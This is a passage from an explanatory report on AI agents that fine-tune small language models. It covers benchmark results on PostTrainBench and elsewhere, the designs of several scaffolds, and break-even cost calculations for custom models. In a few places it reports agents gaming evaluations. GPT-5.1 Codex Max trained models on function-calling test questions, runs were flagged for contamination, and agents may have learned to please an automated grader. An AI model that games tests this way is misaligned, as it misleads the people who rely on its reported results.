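priority = average reward + c × √(ln(parent's visits) ÷ own visits)

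A visit is an experiment on that plan or one of its revisions, and c determines how strongly the system favours plans it has rarely tried. If c is 0.1 and the parent has five visits, a plan with an average score of 0.60 after four visits gets a priority of 0.663, and another with an average of 0.55 after one visit gets 0.677. The system therefore tries the second plan next, while an agent that always continued from the highest score would never return to it.

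TREX improved Qwen3-1.7B on all ten tasks in its test set. In one task, which resembles the support desk's job, the model labels abstracts of cancer research. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, rose from 0.462 to 0.897. Gains were much smaller on tasks where the agent had to build a dataset from scratch. For example, accuracy on computer science questions rose from 53.2% to 58.1%. The reported result is the best of up to 20 rounds, each with several versions, so luck may account for some of the smaller gains.

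Most of TREX's experiments did not help. With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, 38 of 200 experiments after the baseline improved the result, and with Qwen3-Next-80B only 17 did. Changes to the training scheme succeeded slightly more often than changes to the data (22% versus 18% with Gemini). An agent that completes only five or six training runs in ten hours therefore has few chances to find an improvement.

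In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) address lock-in by dividing the work among three kinds of agent. Worker agents each pursue one research direction. Reviewer agents compare the Workers' results with the underlying records, and a main agent decides whether to continue, check, split or revise each direction. The main agent runs no experiments, so it has no half-finished training script of its own to repair. The tools also limit what Workers can change and block their access to the protected test questions. Du and colleagues, who also built DataMaster, report no reward hacking in their PostTrainBench runs.

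ImproveAnyTask has the agent reconsider its method in every round. The agent picks the problem that lowers the score the most, looks for several published methods that address it, and weighs their reported gains against how hard they are to reproduce. It tests the chosen method on a few examples before the full training run. If the new model is no better on a validation set, the next round starts from the old one.

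### How much the added structure helps

Three of these systems were compared by their developers with general scaffolds running the same underlying model. Ma and colleagues instead compared TREX's tree search with two simpler search rules on two tasks, and found the tree search steadier. The scores below come from different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| System and agent model | Test | General scaffold | Special scaffold |
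|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainess, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | PostTrainBench, weighted | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| AutoTrainess, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | PostTrainBench, weighted | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| AutoTrainess, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | PostTrainBench, weighted | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| RSI-Master, Kimi K3 | PostTrainBench, Qwen3-4B only, unweighted | 43.7% (Claude Code) | 54.5% |
| ImproveAnyTask, Claude Opus 4.8 | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 52.3% (Claude Code) | 59.9% |
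| ImproveAnyTask, Claude Opus 4.8 | SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 38.8% (Claude Code) | 47.6% |
| ImproveAnyTask, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 51.8% (Claude Code) | 69.6% |

AutoTrainess gave the weaker DeepSeek model twice the gain it gave GPT-5.4, as one would expect if written procedures mostly make up for missing experience. Its 3.7-point gain with Codex CLI is modest, given that GPT-5.4's overall score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 points in Rank and colleagues' results. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the full system scored 32.6% and the plain command line 26.7%. Removing the training, evaluation or logging procedures lowered the score to between 20.2% and 24.1%, below the plain command line's score, so either the procedures work only as a set or the results are very noisy.

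RSI-Master closed 69% of the gap to the official instruct model, compared with 41% for Claude Code. About a third of its lead came from function calling, where Claude Code's training lowered the base model's score from 64.0% to 38.7%, while RSI-Master's left it almost unchanged at 64.5%. RSI-Master's lead over Kimi Agent Swarm, which also uses several agents, was smaller, at 8.0 points.

ImproveAnyTask has the cleanest test, because the agent could see only about 15% of the questions and the final scores came from the other 85%. Over 11 tasks, Yao and colleagues report average gains of 18.29 points for a base model and 11.97 for its instruct version, measured against the starting models rather than a general scaffold. The compute budget was generous, at up to 24 hours on the equivalent of eight H20 GPUs.

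Training was riskier when it started from an instruct model, one that can already follow instructions. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Code lowered the instruct model's score from 58.7% to 57.3% and Codex lowered it to 53.4%, while ImproveAnyTask raised it to 69.3%. On SuperGPQA, all three lowered the score. An office that starts from an instruct model should be ready to keep the original if training makes it worse.

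The gains may not carry over to other agent models. When Du and colleagues ran AutoTrainess with Kimi K3, it averaged 30.8%, far below Claude Code's 43.7% and barely above the base model's 28.1%. Poor setup of a rival's system could explain the low score, but their own earlier system, DataMaster, did little better, at 31.4%. In its original test on a smaller model, DataMaster had beaten Claude Code by nearly 20 points. Stronger agent models may have made some of the older systems' help unnecessary, or the fixed procedures may have suited Kimi K3 poorly. An office considering such a scaffold should compare it with a plain coding agent on its own tuning set, using the same model and the same number of GPU-hours.

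## How good the trained models are

By November 2026, the best agents could close about four fifths of the gap between one small base model and the version its developer released. In March 2026, the best agent had closed about a third of the gap, averaged over four base models, and much of that gain came from teaching the models to answer in a readable form.

### The March 2026 results

In the first results that Rank and colleagues published for PostTrainBench, the models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2% overall. Without any training, the base models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when given a few worked examples in the prompt. The official instruct models scored 51.1%.

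Agents had improved quickly up to that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, closing about 6% of the gap. Opus 4.5, released that November, closed 22%, and Opus 4.6 closed 36%. Weaker agents, running on GLM 4.7, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking, produced models that scored about the same as the untrained ones or slightly lower. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a usable model.

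The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where official training raised scores less, so a point on AIME 2025 counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. The last column below shows each of Opus 4.6's gains multiplied by the benchmark's weight.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, examples in prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Points added to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
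| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 5.6 |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 1.9 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 1.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.7 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0.6 |

Function calling and GPQA account for 60% of the gain, and scores on both tests depend heavily on the form of the answer. Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gap on GPQA, but its models averaged only 25.5%, and random guessing gives 25%. A model that guessed at random, but had learned to give its answer in a form the scoring script could read, would have closed about 60% of the gap. Most of the other agents' models still scored below 25% after training.

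Apart from function calling, ten hours of training did no better than giving the untrained models examples in the prompt. Without function calling, and with the other weights scaled up to sum to one, the models Opus 4.6 trained score 18.9% and the untrained models with examples score 19.4%. The comparison is not exact, because the runs with examples also left out the chat formatting, which base models handle badly. The formatting seems to matter a lot on GSM8K. The standard evaluation already includes ten worked examples for GSM8K, yet the base models score more than twice as high without the chat formatting. A trained model does have the practical advantage of not needing examples in every prompt.

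The best agent in the ICML 2026 version of the paper scored 27.9%, below the roughly 30% that Rank and colleagues expected from teaching models only to follow instructions and format their answers.

### The November 2026 standing

More recent scores come from version 1.2 of the benchmark and cover one target model, Qwen3-4B. Zheng and colleagues list the results published on the official leaderboard as of 5 November 2026, along with their own test of GLM-5.3. The last column is calculated from their figures.

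| Agent model | Scaffold | Overall score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 15.49 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek Harness | 36.56 | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 39.01 | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 39.37 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 39.92 | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 46.31 | 67% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex CLI | 46.45 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 47.84 | 71% |
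| Gemini 4 Argon | OpenCode | 47.92 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Locus | 50.23 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 50.81 | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 53.68 | 83% |
| None (official instruct model) | – | 61.23 | 100% |

Fable 5.1's 53.68 is not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 23.2%, because version 1.2 dropped function calling and Fable 5.1's score is for a single target model. The first difference can be corrected by removing function calling from the March averages and scaling the remaining weights up to sum to one, which gives the version 1.2 weights. The March averages then become 8.0% for the base models, 18.9% for Opus 4.6 and 48.4% for the official models. Opus 4.6 therefore closed 27% of the gap between the base and official models, compared with 83% for Fable 5.1.

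Part of that increase may come from the choice of target model. With examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% overall in March, compared with 18.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, 10.8% for SmolLM3-3B and 8.9% for Gemma-3-4B. A more capable base model gives the agent more existing ability to draw on and also produces higher raw scores. If an agent closed 83% of the gap averaged over all four models, its score on the six remaining tests would be only about 42%.

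Open models have improved too. In March, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than leaving the target model untrained, but their successors in the November table close about half the gap.

Small differences in the table mean little. In March, the standard deviation of overall scores between runs ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points, even though each score was averaged over four target models. So Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could be chance, but its 17-point lead over GLM-5.3 almost certainly is not.

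Some of the lower scores probably include runs that were given the base model's score. Opus 5 scored 50.2 in the Locus scaffold and 39.9 in Claude Code, and nearly all of the difference comes from HumanEval and writing. Its HumanEval score in Claude Code was 36.59%, identical to the base model's. The judges may have reset those runs to the base score for contamination, or the agent may have delivered no working model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.45% on HumanEval, about midway between the base score and the low 80s that most of the other agents reached, which is consistent with half of its runs having received the base score. If so, the leaderboard partly measures how reliably an agent delivers a valid model, and an agent's average may understate how good its valid models are.

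### Where agents match the official model

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The scores with examples in the prompt come from the March version, so they are only a rough guide.

| Benchmark | Base | Base, examples in prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Official instruct | Gap closed by Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
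| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 9.0% | 21.0% | 25.3% | 53.3% | 44% |
| GPQA | 13.4% | 29.9% | 38.4% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 41.9% | 74.4% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 93.8% | 95% |
| HealthBench | 13.4% | 21.8% | 43.1% | 53.9% | 52.7% | 103% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 3.4% | 19.2% | 89.3% | 93.7% | 86.8% | 108% |
| HumanEval | 36.6% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 81.1% | 77.4% | 109% |

The model that Fable 5.1 trained matches or beats the official model on writing, health advice and code, and comes close on grade-school mathematics. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained beats the official model on writing and code but is well behind on health advice. On competition mathematics, no agent with published results reached half of the official model's score.

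Fable 5.1 finished 7.55 points below the official model overall, and 6.9 of those points came from AIME. On the other five tests together, it closed 98% of the gap. AIME makes up more than a quarter of the whole gap for Qwen3-4B because it has the largest weight and official training raised the model's score on it by 50 points.

Of the 30 AIME problems, the base model solves one, Fable 5.1's models solve 7.6 on average and the official model solves 16. Among the other agents, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol all scored 21.0%, and Kimi K3 scored 20.2% despite being almost 15 points behind Fable 5.1 overall. Such similar results from agents of different strength suggest a common obstacle, which could be the ten-hour budget or the agents' habit of staying with supervised fine-tuning after it has stopped helping. The highest AIME score that Zheng and colleagues report is 26.67%,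 half the official model's, from a GLM-5.3 agent they had trained on records of earlier training runs.

The trained models now score well above chance on GPQA. But the base model reached 29.9% with examples in the prompt, and Fable 5.1's training improved on that by less than eight points. GPQA depends heavily on scientific knowledge, and a few hours of fine-tuning is a poor way to add much of it to a model with 4 billion weights.

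### How much is still format

Scores with examples in the prompt give a rough way to distinguish gains from learning the answer format from other gains. Under the version 1.2 weights, untrained Qwen3-4B scores about 31 with examples, roughly twice its 15.49 without them. Fable 5.1's model scores almost 23 points above the score with examples. About 40% of its total gain over the score without examples was therefore available from a prompt, which is a clear change from March.

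Writing and health advice make up about 60% of the gain beyond prompting, and GPT-5-mini grades both. In the March version, the writing test compares the trained model's text with text from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, so a score of 93.7% means that GPT-5-mini nearly always chose the trained model's text. Agents can run the evaluation repeatedly, so they may have partly learned what this grader scores highly. The writing may also have improved, but measuring how much would require human readers or a different grader.

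Agents plausibly do well on these two tests because an agent's own model writes far better than the target model, so it can write the training examples itself. Rank and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5 do this when training Gemma-3-4B to give health advice. Claude invented questions, such as one from a patient who had had headaches for a few days, and wrote suitable answers. This amounts to distillation from a frontier model, which works best where a good example is enough to show the target model what to do. A long mathematical argument is much harder to imitate.

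HumanEval is scored automatically, and eight of the 11 published results in the November table beat the official score, so one lucky run can't explain the result. However, the official score was fairly easy to beat. The untrained model already solved 67.7% of the problems with examples in the prompt, and the official version solves 77.4%. Fable 5.1's lead over the official version is six problems out of 164. In March, Opus 4.6 received most of its contamination flags on HumanEval.

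### Narrow wins over official models

Agents had beaten official models on single tests even in March. Rank and colleagues describe three cases.

| Target model | Test | Agent's model | Official instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | GPQA | 33% | 31% |

The first result, by GPT-5.1 Codex Max, is the best known. Google built the official Gemma model for general use, while the agent's model only had to produce correct function calls, so it should do better at that task even though its training was much cheaper. Beating an engineer who had the same ten hours, GPU and single target would be more impressive, but PostTrainBench has no such comparison.

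The Gemma result also needs some caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on function-calling test questions. Rank and colleagues do not say that the 89% came from one of those runs, and the scoring rules would have reset any run the judge flagged. But given the agent's record, its best score needs to be repeated in a clean run before anyone relies on it.

SmolLM3 is the better example because Hugging Face had specifically trained the official version to use tools, so the agent was competing with people who had worked on the same skill. The agent's lead was smaller, at seven points.

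The GPQA win is too small to rule out chance. The lead of two percentage points is about nine of GPQA's 448 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The March results also covered 22 combinations of agent model, scaffold and reasoning setting, each tried on 28 pairs of target model and benchmark. Among more than 600 results, a few would beat a weak official score by luck.

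The agents' three wins were against the official models that scored lowest on those tests, and none was against a Qwen model. On function calling, the four official models average 85.0%. Gemma scores 67% and SmolLM3 84%, so the two Qwen models must average about 94%. When scores are averaged across the four target models, no agent in March beat the official models on any benchmark.

Anyone can download the official model for free, and an accounts office has no reason to follow PostTrainBench's rule against starting from it. A model that closes 83% of the gap is a good sign of the agent's ability, but for most purposes the office would be better off with the official model. Custom training is worthwhile only if the result beats the official model on the office's own test.

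The office can also have the agent train the official model further. In the earlier ImproveAnyTask results, this raised the score considerably in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the task and the scaffold. When the model starts from a higher score, teaching it to follow a format helps less, and the result depends more on good data.

Function calling is still the closest test to invoice processing, but version 1.2 doesn't include it, so the November scores don't measure it. The March results show that agents can score well, but not reliably. Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs, and GPT-5.4 averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 38.8. An office that got a bad model from one run would have good reason to try again.

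### Evidence from other tests

MLE-bench comes closer to comparing agents with people who had the same narrow aim. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. Some involve classifying images, so they are more relevant to the laboratory's slides than anything in PostTrainBench. Rank and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which agents with an elaborate scaffold reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions.

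That is good evidence that agents can build competitive specialist models when someone else has prepared the data and defined the score. It predates every agent in the November table, so it is better read as a lower limit on what agents can do now. Past competitions are also a weaker test because winning methods are often public, so an agent may start with information about which approach worked.

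*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* compares agents with people more directly. Enthusiasts have found a series of ways to train a small GPT-2 model faster, and the benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce them. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup, even with hints. Making pretraining more efficient is further from the office's needs than fine-tuning, and this result is also from 2025.

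In the same year, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it sped up some research tasks but could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. The same model closed only about 6% of the gap on PostTrainBench, so neither result should guide expectations of current agents.

Ma and colleagues tested TREX on ten domain tasks, which resemble ordinary work more closely than the other tests do. Performance improved on all ten, but the gain was large for labelling cancer research and small for computer science questions, which suggests that the result depends on whether suitable data already exists. MLE-bench supplies the data, so agents don't face that difficulty. PostTrainBench requires agents to find their own, but the web has plenty of data similar to its test questions. For example, agents trained models on MBPP, a public set of Python exercises, for HumanEval, and on public collections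 of function calls for BFCL.

### Conditions that the benchmarks leave out

No public dataset is a close substitute for an office's own ledger. The office's data may be spread over scanned letters, spreadsheets and an accounting system that changed three years ago, and some of the entries will be wrong. An agent that is good at finding the right public dataset may be much worse at joining these records correctly, and none of the benchmarks described here tests that. A realistic test would give the agent a folder of mixed and partly incorrect records and score it on documents from the following month.

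The benchmarks also give the agent a fixed goal. On PostTrainBench, it knows from the start which score it has to raise. An office may ask for a model that "handles the invoices" and discover only from the first results that it cares more about duplicate payments than about account codes. Asking a good question at the start could then help more than several hours of training, but PostTrainBench's rules prohibit the agent from asking the user anything.

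The work on PostTrainBench ends after ten hours, when the agent hands in its model, but an office would use the model for months or years. In a single year, the office might add account codes, a large supplier might change its invoice layout, and a software update might break the loading script. Each time, the agent would have to notice the fault, find the cause and repair it without damaging what already worked, perhaps with only its notes from earlier runs. PostTrainBench doesn't test this, so an agent that scored 53.68 could be worse at it than one with a lower score. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same system for a simulated year and count the invoices it got wrong each month.

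## What one custom model costs and when it pays

Computing for a small custom model usually costs less than $75 per training run. Once an agent does the engineering, most of the remaining cost is for people's time explaining the task, labelling examples and checking results. An office recovers these costs only if the custom model stays cheaper to use or makes fewer mistakes than a general one for long enough.

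### The parts of the bill

| Cost | When it arises | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens | Every training run | $1 to $33 |
| GPU time | Every training run | $0.30 to $40 |
| Labels | Before the first run and after changes to the task | 13 hours for 800 invoices, at a minute each |
| Specification, testing and review | Before and after every run | Hours to days |
| Serving | As long as the model is in use | About $550 a month for a small rented GPU that is always on |
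| Retraining | When the task or the inputs change | Another run, plus new labels and review |

PostTrainBench lists API token costs from under $35 to about $910 "per run", which almost certainly means all 28 pairs of model and benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code cost about $420 per run, yet the single HumanEval job described earlier cost only $4.62. Dividing $420 by 28 gives a more plausible average of $15 per trained model.

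| Agent, March 2026 | API cost for all 28 models | Average per model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Claude Code) | $910 | $33 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | $600–750 | $21–27 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) | $420 | $15 | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | $85 | $3 | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex CLI) | Under $35 | Under $1.25 | 21.4% |

More expensive agents did not reliably produce better models. GPT-5.2 came within two points of Opus 4.6's score at less than a tenth of the cost, and the most expensive agent produced models no better than the untrained ones.

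GPU time adds as much as $30 per model if the agent uses all ten hours, but many jobs need much less. In the Hugging Face tutorial *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), Claude Code trains a model with 0.6 billion weights in about 20 minutes on a small GPU that rents for $0.75 an hour. The tutorial puts the GPU cost at about $0.30, excluding Claude's tokens. For full training runs, it estimates $1–2 for models below a billion weights, $5–15 for one to three billion and $15–40 for three to seven billion.

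### The break-even formula

If a custom model costs F to build, and each use costs g with a general model and c with the custom one, the custom model has paid for itself after N uses:

N = F ÷ (g − c)

A custom model that costs $2,000 to build and saves a tenth of a cent per use breaks even after two million uses. The build cost should include only the extra cost of training. It should exclude the cost of preparing a test and some agreed answers, because the office needs those even to choose a good prompt.

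A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so a monthly version of the formula is more practical. If V is the number of uses per month and M is the monthly cost of the server and of retraining, then:

months to break even = F ÷ (V × (g − c) − M)

If M is as large as the monthly saving on uses, the model never pays for itself.

Both g and c should also include the cost of mistakes, so each is the price of running the model once plus the error rate times the cost of an error. If a misrouted support message wastes ten cents of staff time, one percentage point of accuracy is worth a tenth of a cent per message, which can be more than the price of processing the message with a small general model.

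### A classifier that reads a million messages a month

Suppose the support desk belongs to a large online shop and receives a million messages a month. For each message, a general model reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and examples, then the 300-token message itself, and replies with a category and a short reason in 20 tokens.

Anthropic's product page *Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, each message costs $0.0054, and the monthly total is $5,400. Anthropic discounts recently processed text by up to 90%. With the full discount on the instructions, the cost falls to $0.0009 per message, or $900 a month. The shop should therefore set up this discount before it considers training a model.

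The next table shows the estimated cost of building a custom model, with people's time priced at $50 an hour. The estimate includes three training runs because results vary so much between runs.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens and GPU time | Three runs at $55 each | $165 |
| Labels | 900 messages, one minute each | $750 |
| Specification, testing and review | 25 hours | $1,250 |
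| Total | | $2,165 |

The trained model doesn't need the long instructions, and one small GPU should handle this volume easily. The GPU costs $548 a month at Hugging Face's price of $0.75 an hour. Retraining once a quarter takes one run and four hours of people's time, which adds $85 a month, so M is $633.

The custom model saves $267 a month compared with the discounted general model, and pays for itself in about eight months. If the shop had been paying the full $5,400, the custom model would pay for itself in two weeks. With ten million messages a month and two servers, it would do so in nine days, even compared with the discounted price.

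Sorting the messages overnight wouldn't change the result much. The shop could rent the GPU for an hour or two a night, at perhaps $50 a month, but Anthropic also halves its price for work that can wait. If the two discounts combine, the general model costs $450 a month and the custom model takes seven months to pay for itself.

People's time makes up 92% of the cost of building the model. If agents and GPUs were free, the total would fall only from $2,165 to $2,000. Once it is running, the server is the largest cost.

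All of this assumes the two models are equally accurate. If each misrouted message costs ten cents, a one-point difference in accuracy is worth $1,000 a month, more than the general model's whole bill. Accuracy on the shop's own test therefore matters at least as much as the price of tokens.

### A task done 50 times a month

Now suppose the accounts office wants a model to compare 50 supplier statements a month with the office's ledger. For each statement, the model reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and a 3,000-token document, then writes a 500-token answer. Without discounts, Claude Haiku 4.5 costs about one cent per statement, or 53 cents a month and $6.30 a year.

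Even if the custom model ran for free on a computer the office already owned, the savings would take 26 years to cover the $165 spent on training runs and more than 300 years to cover the full $2,165. One hour of an employee's time costs as much as eight years of using the general model. The 30-cent job in the Hugging Face tutorial would pay for itself in 29 uses, but only if nobody spent time on labels or checks.

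A custom model could also save money by being more accurate. If the general model gets 90% of the statements right and the custom one 96%, the custom model prevents three mistakes a month. If each mistake takes 15 minutes to fix, that saves $37.50 a month, about 70 times the saving on tokens, but the payback time is still almost five years.

For a task this small, custom training makes sense only if automation also reduces the human work. With one training run and a total of four hours of human work, the model would cost $255 and pay for itself in about seven months. Those four hours would have to cover the labels, the test and the review, which might be possible if the office already had clean records with reliable answers.

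### Services that run the training

Several companies offer agent-run fine-tuning, but they leave different amounts of work to the customer. With the Hugging Face tools, the user chooses the dataset, and the agent checks its format, picks a GPU, writes the training script and estimates the cost. The user approves the job before it starts. According to the Hugging Face tutorial, badly formatted data is the most common reason for failed training. The tutorial recommends a short trial first, because a 50-cent test can prevent a $30 failure.

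Amazon's service requires more work from the user. *Agent-guided workflows to accelerate model customization in Amazon SageMaker AI*, a post by Amazon staff republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes an agent that asks about the task, recommends a method and writes notebooks of code for training, evaluation and deployment. The user confirms the plan, reviews the code and runs it. Amazon claims that work that used to take months now takes days, but gives no measurements.

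Pioneer, a service Fastino Labs launched in April 2026, automates more of the process, including retraining. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training takes two to five minutes for small classification models and 10 to 30 minutes for models that write text. For classification, the agent typically uses only 100 to 200 examples.

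When a deployed model makes mistakes, the system repairs it as follows.

1. The agent groups the logged failures and separates those that training could fix from those with other causes, such as a badly written prompt.
2. It tests the deployed model on new inputs of the same kind to confirm that each weakness is real.
3. It builds a dataset from corrected failures, similar inputs with different right answers, and some of the old training data.
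4. It retrains from the original base model and rejects the result if more than two previously correct answers in a check set are now wrong.

On a task with 30 kinds of customer request, this raised accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%. In tests with increasingly faulty logs, retraining on everything lowered scores by up to 43 points, while the agent improved or preserved them in all seven cases. These are the developer's own results, and the logs came from public benchmarks rather than paying customers. The agent also tests each new model on the same logged failures it drew corrections from, which may inflate the scores.

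Pioneer claims that teams who fine-tune small models themselves typically need weeks to get reliable results but, like Amazon, gives no measurements. No published study appears to measure how many engineer hours an agent saves on fine-tuning. A useful study would give the same task to engineers with and without an agent, and count the time they spend on labeling, review and failed runs.

The closest evidence is indirect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of a length at which they succeed half the time. Suppose such a task takes an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour. Each attempt by the model costs $30, and a success takes two attempts on average. If an engineer needs an hour to check each attempt, the total is $260, including $200 for checking, compared with $1,000 for the engineer to do the task.

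### Shopify's model in production

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, gives an unusually detailed account of a custom model in daily use. Its assistant turns a shop owner's request into a workflow for Flow, the company's automation tool. This feature originally ran on a closed frontier model. Shopify replaced that model with a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which it claims is 68% cheaper, 2.2 times as fast and better at the task. The company gives no dollar figures and doesn't say whether the 68% includes training or engineers' time.

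Engineers did most of the work of building the system. They had no conversations to train the model on, so they started with workflows that shop owners had built by hand. A stronger model wrote a plausible request for each workflow, and the engineers reconstructed the steps an ideal agent would take to build it. Shopify says this was most of the engineering effort. The engineers also wrote software that converts Flow's internal format to Python and back. With the same training data, generating Python instead of Flow's format raised the share of workflows without formal errors by 22 percentage points and the share that did what the user wanted by 13.

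The model then matched the old system on 300 handmade test cases, but when Shopify gave it 1% of the traffic, shop owners activated its workflows 35% less often than the old system's. They were asking for things the training data did not cover, such as changes to existing workflows. Shopify adjusted a language-model judge to agree with human ratings of hundreds of conversations, used it to find the weak areas and added training examples. The company says this closed the gap within two weeks.

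Shopify's system now retrains the model automatically every week. A judge scores recent conversations, and the system adds good ones to the training data and sets poor ones aside for review. Engineers designed this fixed pipeline, and Shopify does not describe a coding agent building any of it. The case therefore supports using custom models for high-volume tasks, but provides little evidence about models that agents build.

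Each training run takes 12 hours on two groups of H200 GPUs. If each group has eight, as is usual, a run uses 192 GPU-hours. That would cost around $500 a week even at the price Rank and colleagues assume for the older H100. Engineering probably cost far more. If four engineers earning $200,000 a year spent six months on the project, their time cost $400,000. A 68% saving would recover that in a year if Shopify had been spending about $590,000 a year on the general model. If agents did three quarters of the engineering at negligible cost, the required spending would fall to about $147,000, and much smaller companies could justify a similar project.

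### General models keep getting cheaper

These calculations assume that the general model's price stays the same. That price is likely to fall, which would reduce the value of a custom model the office has already paid for.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured what it cost to reach a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, so that the cost of long answers was counted. Among the best-value models, the cost of the same performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year, but the decline depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7 for the lowest.

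Routine office tasks are probably closer to the low end, since small models can already do many of them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a similar estimate for economy models, with token prices halving every 1.1 years, but finds no clear trend for flagship models.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 listed prices and thousands of benchmark scores to estimate how token prices changed at constant capability. Prices fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval about 10% to 59%), but Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026. The decline came entirely from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Existing models' prices barely changed, so an office benefits only if it switches models and retests its prompts.

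In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a much faster decline, by a factor of 13 a year. According to Zhu, the underlying research tracks the cheapest way to complete a task across models and settings. Zhu's figures per completed task show no clear decline, but they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's frontier, so they can't confirm or refute Epoch's result.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in price per year |
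|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to complete a task | 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed performance, best-value models | 80–90% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest-scoring group on GPQA | 41% |
| Du | Tokens from economy models | 47% |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability | 40% |

Even the slower rates change the result of the classifier example. If the general model's $900 monthly bill falls smoothly by 41% a year while the custom model still costs $633 a month, the general model becomes cheaper after eight months. By then the custom model has saved about $1,000, less than half of what it cost to build, so a project that looked worthwhile at fixed prices loses money.

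Actual prices move in steps and sometimes rise. The input price of Anthropic's small models rose from $0.25 per million tokens for Claude 3 Haiku to $0.80 for Haiku 3.5 and $1 for Haiku 4.5 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). The models also improved, but an office whose task was already easy gained little from that. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, is about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5, according to *AI agents*, eChai Ventures' reading list for company founders.

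If that saving applied to the support messages, the general model would cost $225 a month, and the custom model's server alone would cost more than twice as much. The shop would need about 2.8 million messages a month just to break even on running costs. At ten million a month, the custom model would still pay for itself in about two months, so falling prices are much less likely to make a custom model a bad investment for high-volume tasks.

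Custom models benefit from some of the same progress. Better open base models need less training, and cheaper agents make retraining less expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that technical improvements, not counting cheaper hardware, cut the cost of getting the same performance from open models by about a factor of three a year. An office has to retrain on a newer base model to get most of that benefit, and it should test each new general model before paying to retrain.

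## Whether cheap training can replace learning on the job

Custom training can be worthwhile when a firm repeats one task many thousands of times. Most jobs, however, combine many smaller tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that this is why training pipelines won't replace workers.

Over dinner, a biologist told Patel and an AI researcher that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (an immune cell that swallows debris and microbes) or only looked like one. She thought AI would struggle with this. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel counters that people are valuable because employers don't need to build "schleppy training loops" for every small part of the job.

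### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. A job consists of many small tasks that depend on judgement and local knowledge, and they differ between workplaces and from day to day.
2. People learn these tasks from explanations and experience, without a separate training programme for each.
3. Current AI systems have no reliable and efficient way to do the same.
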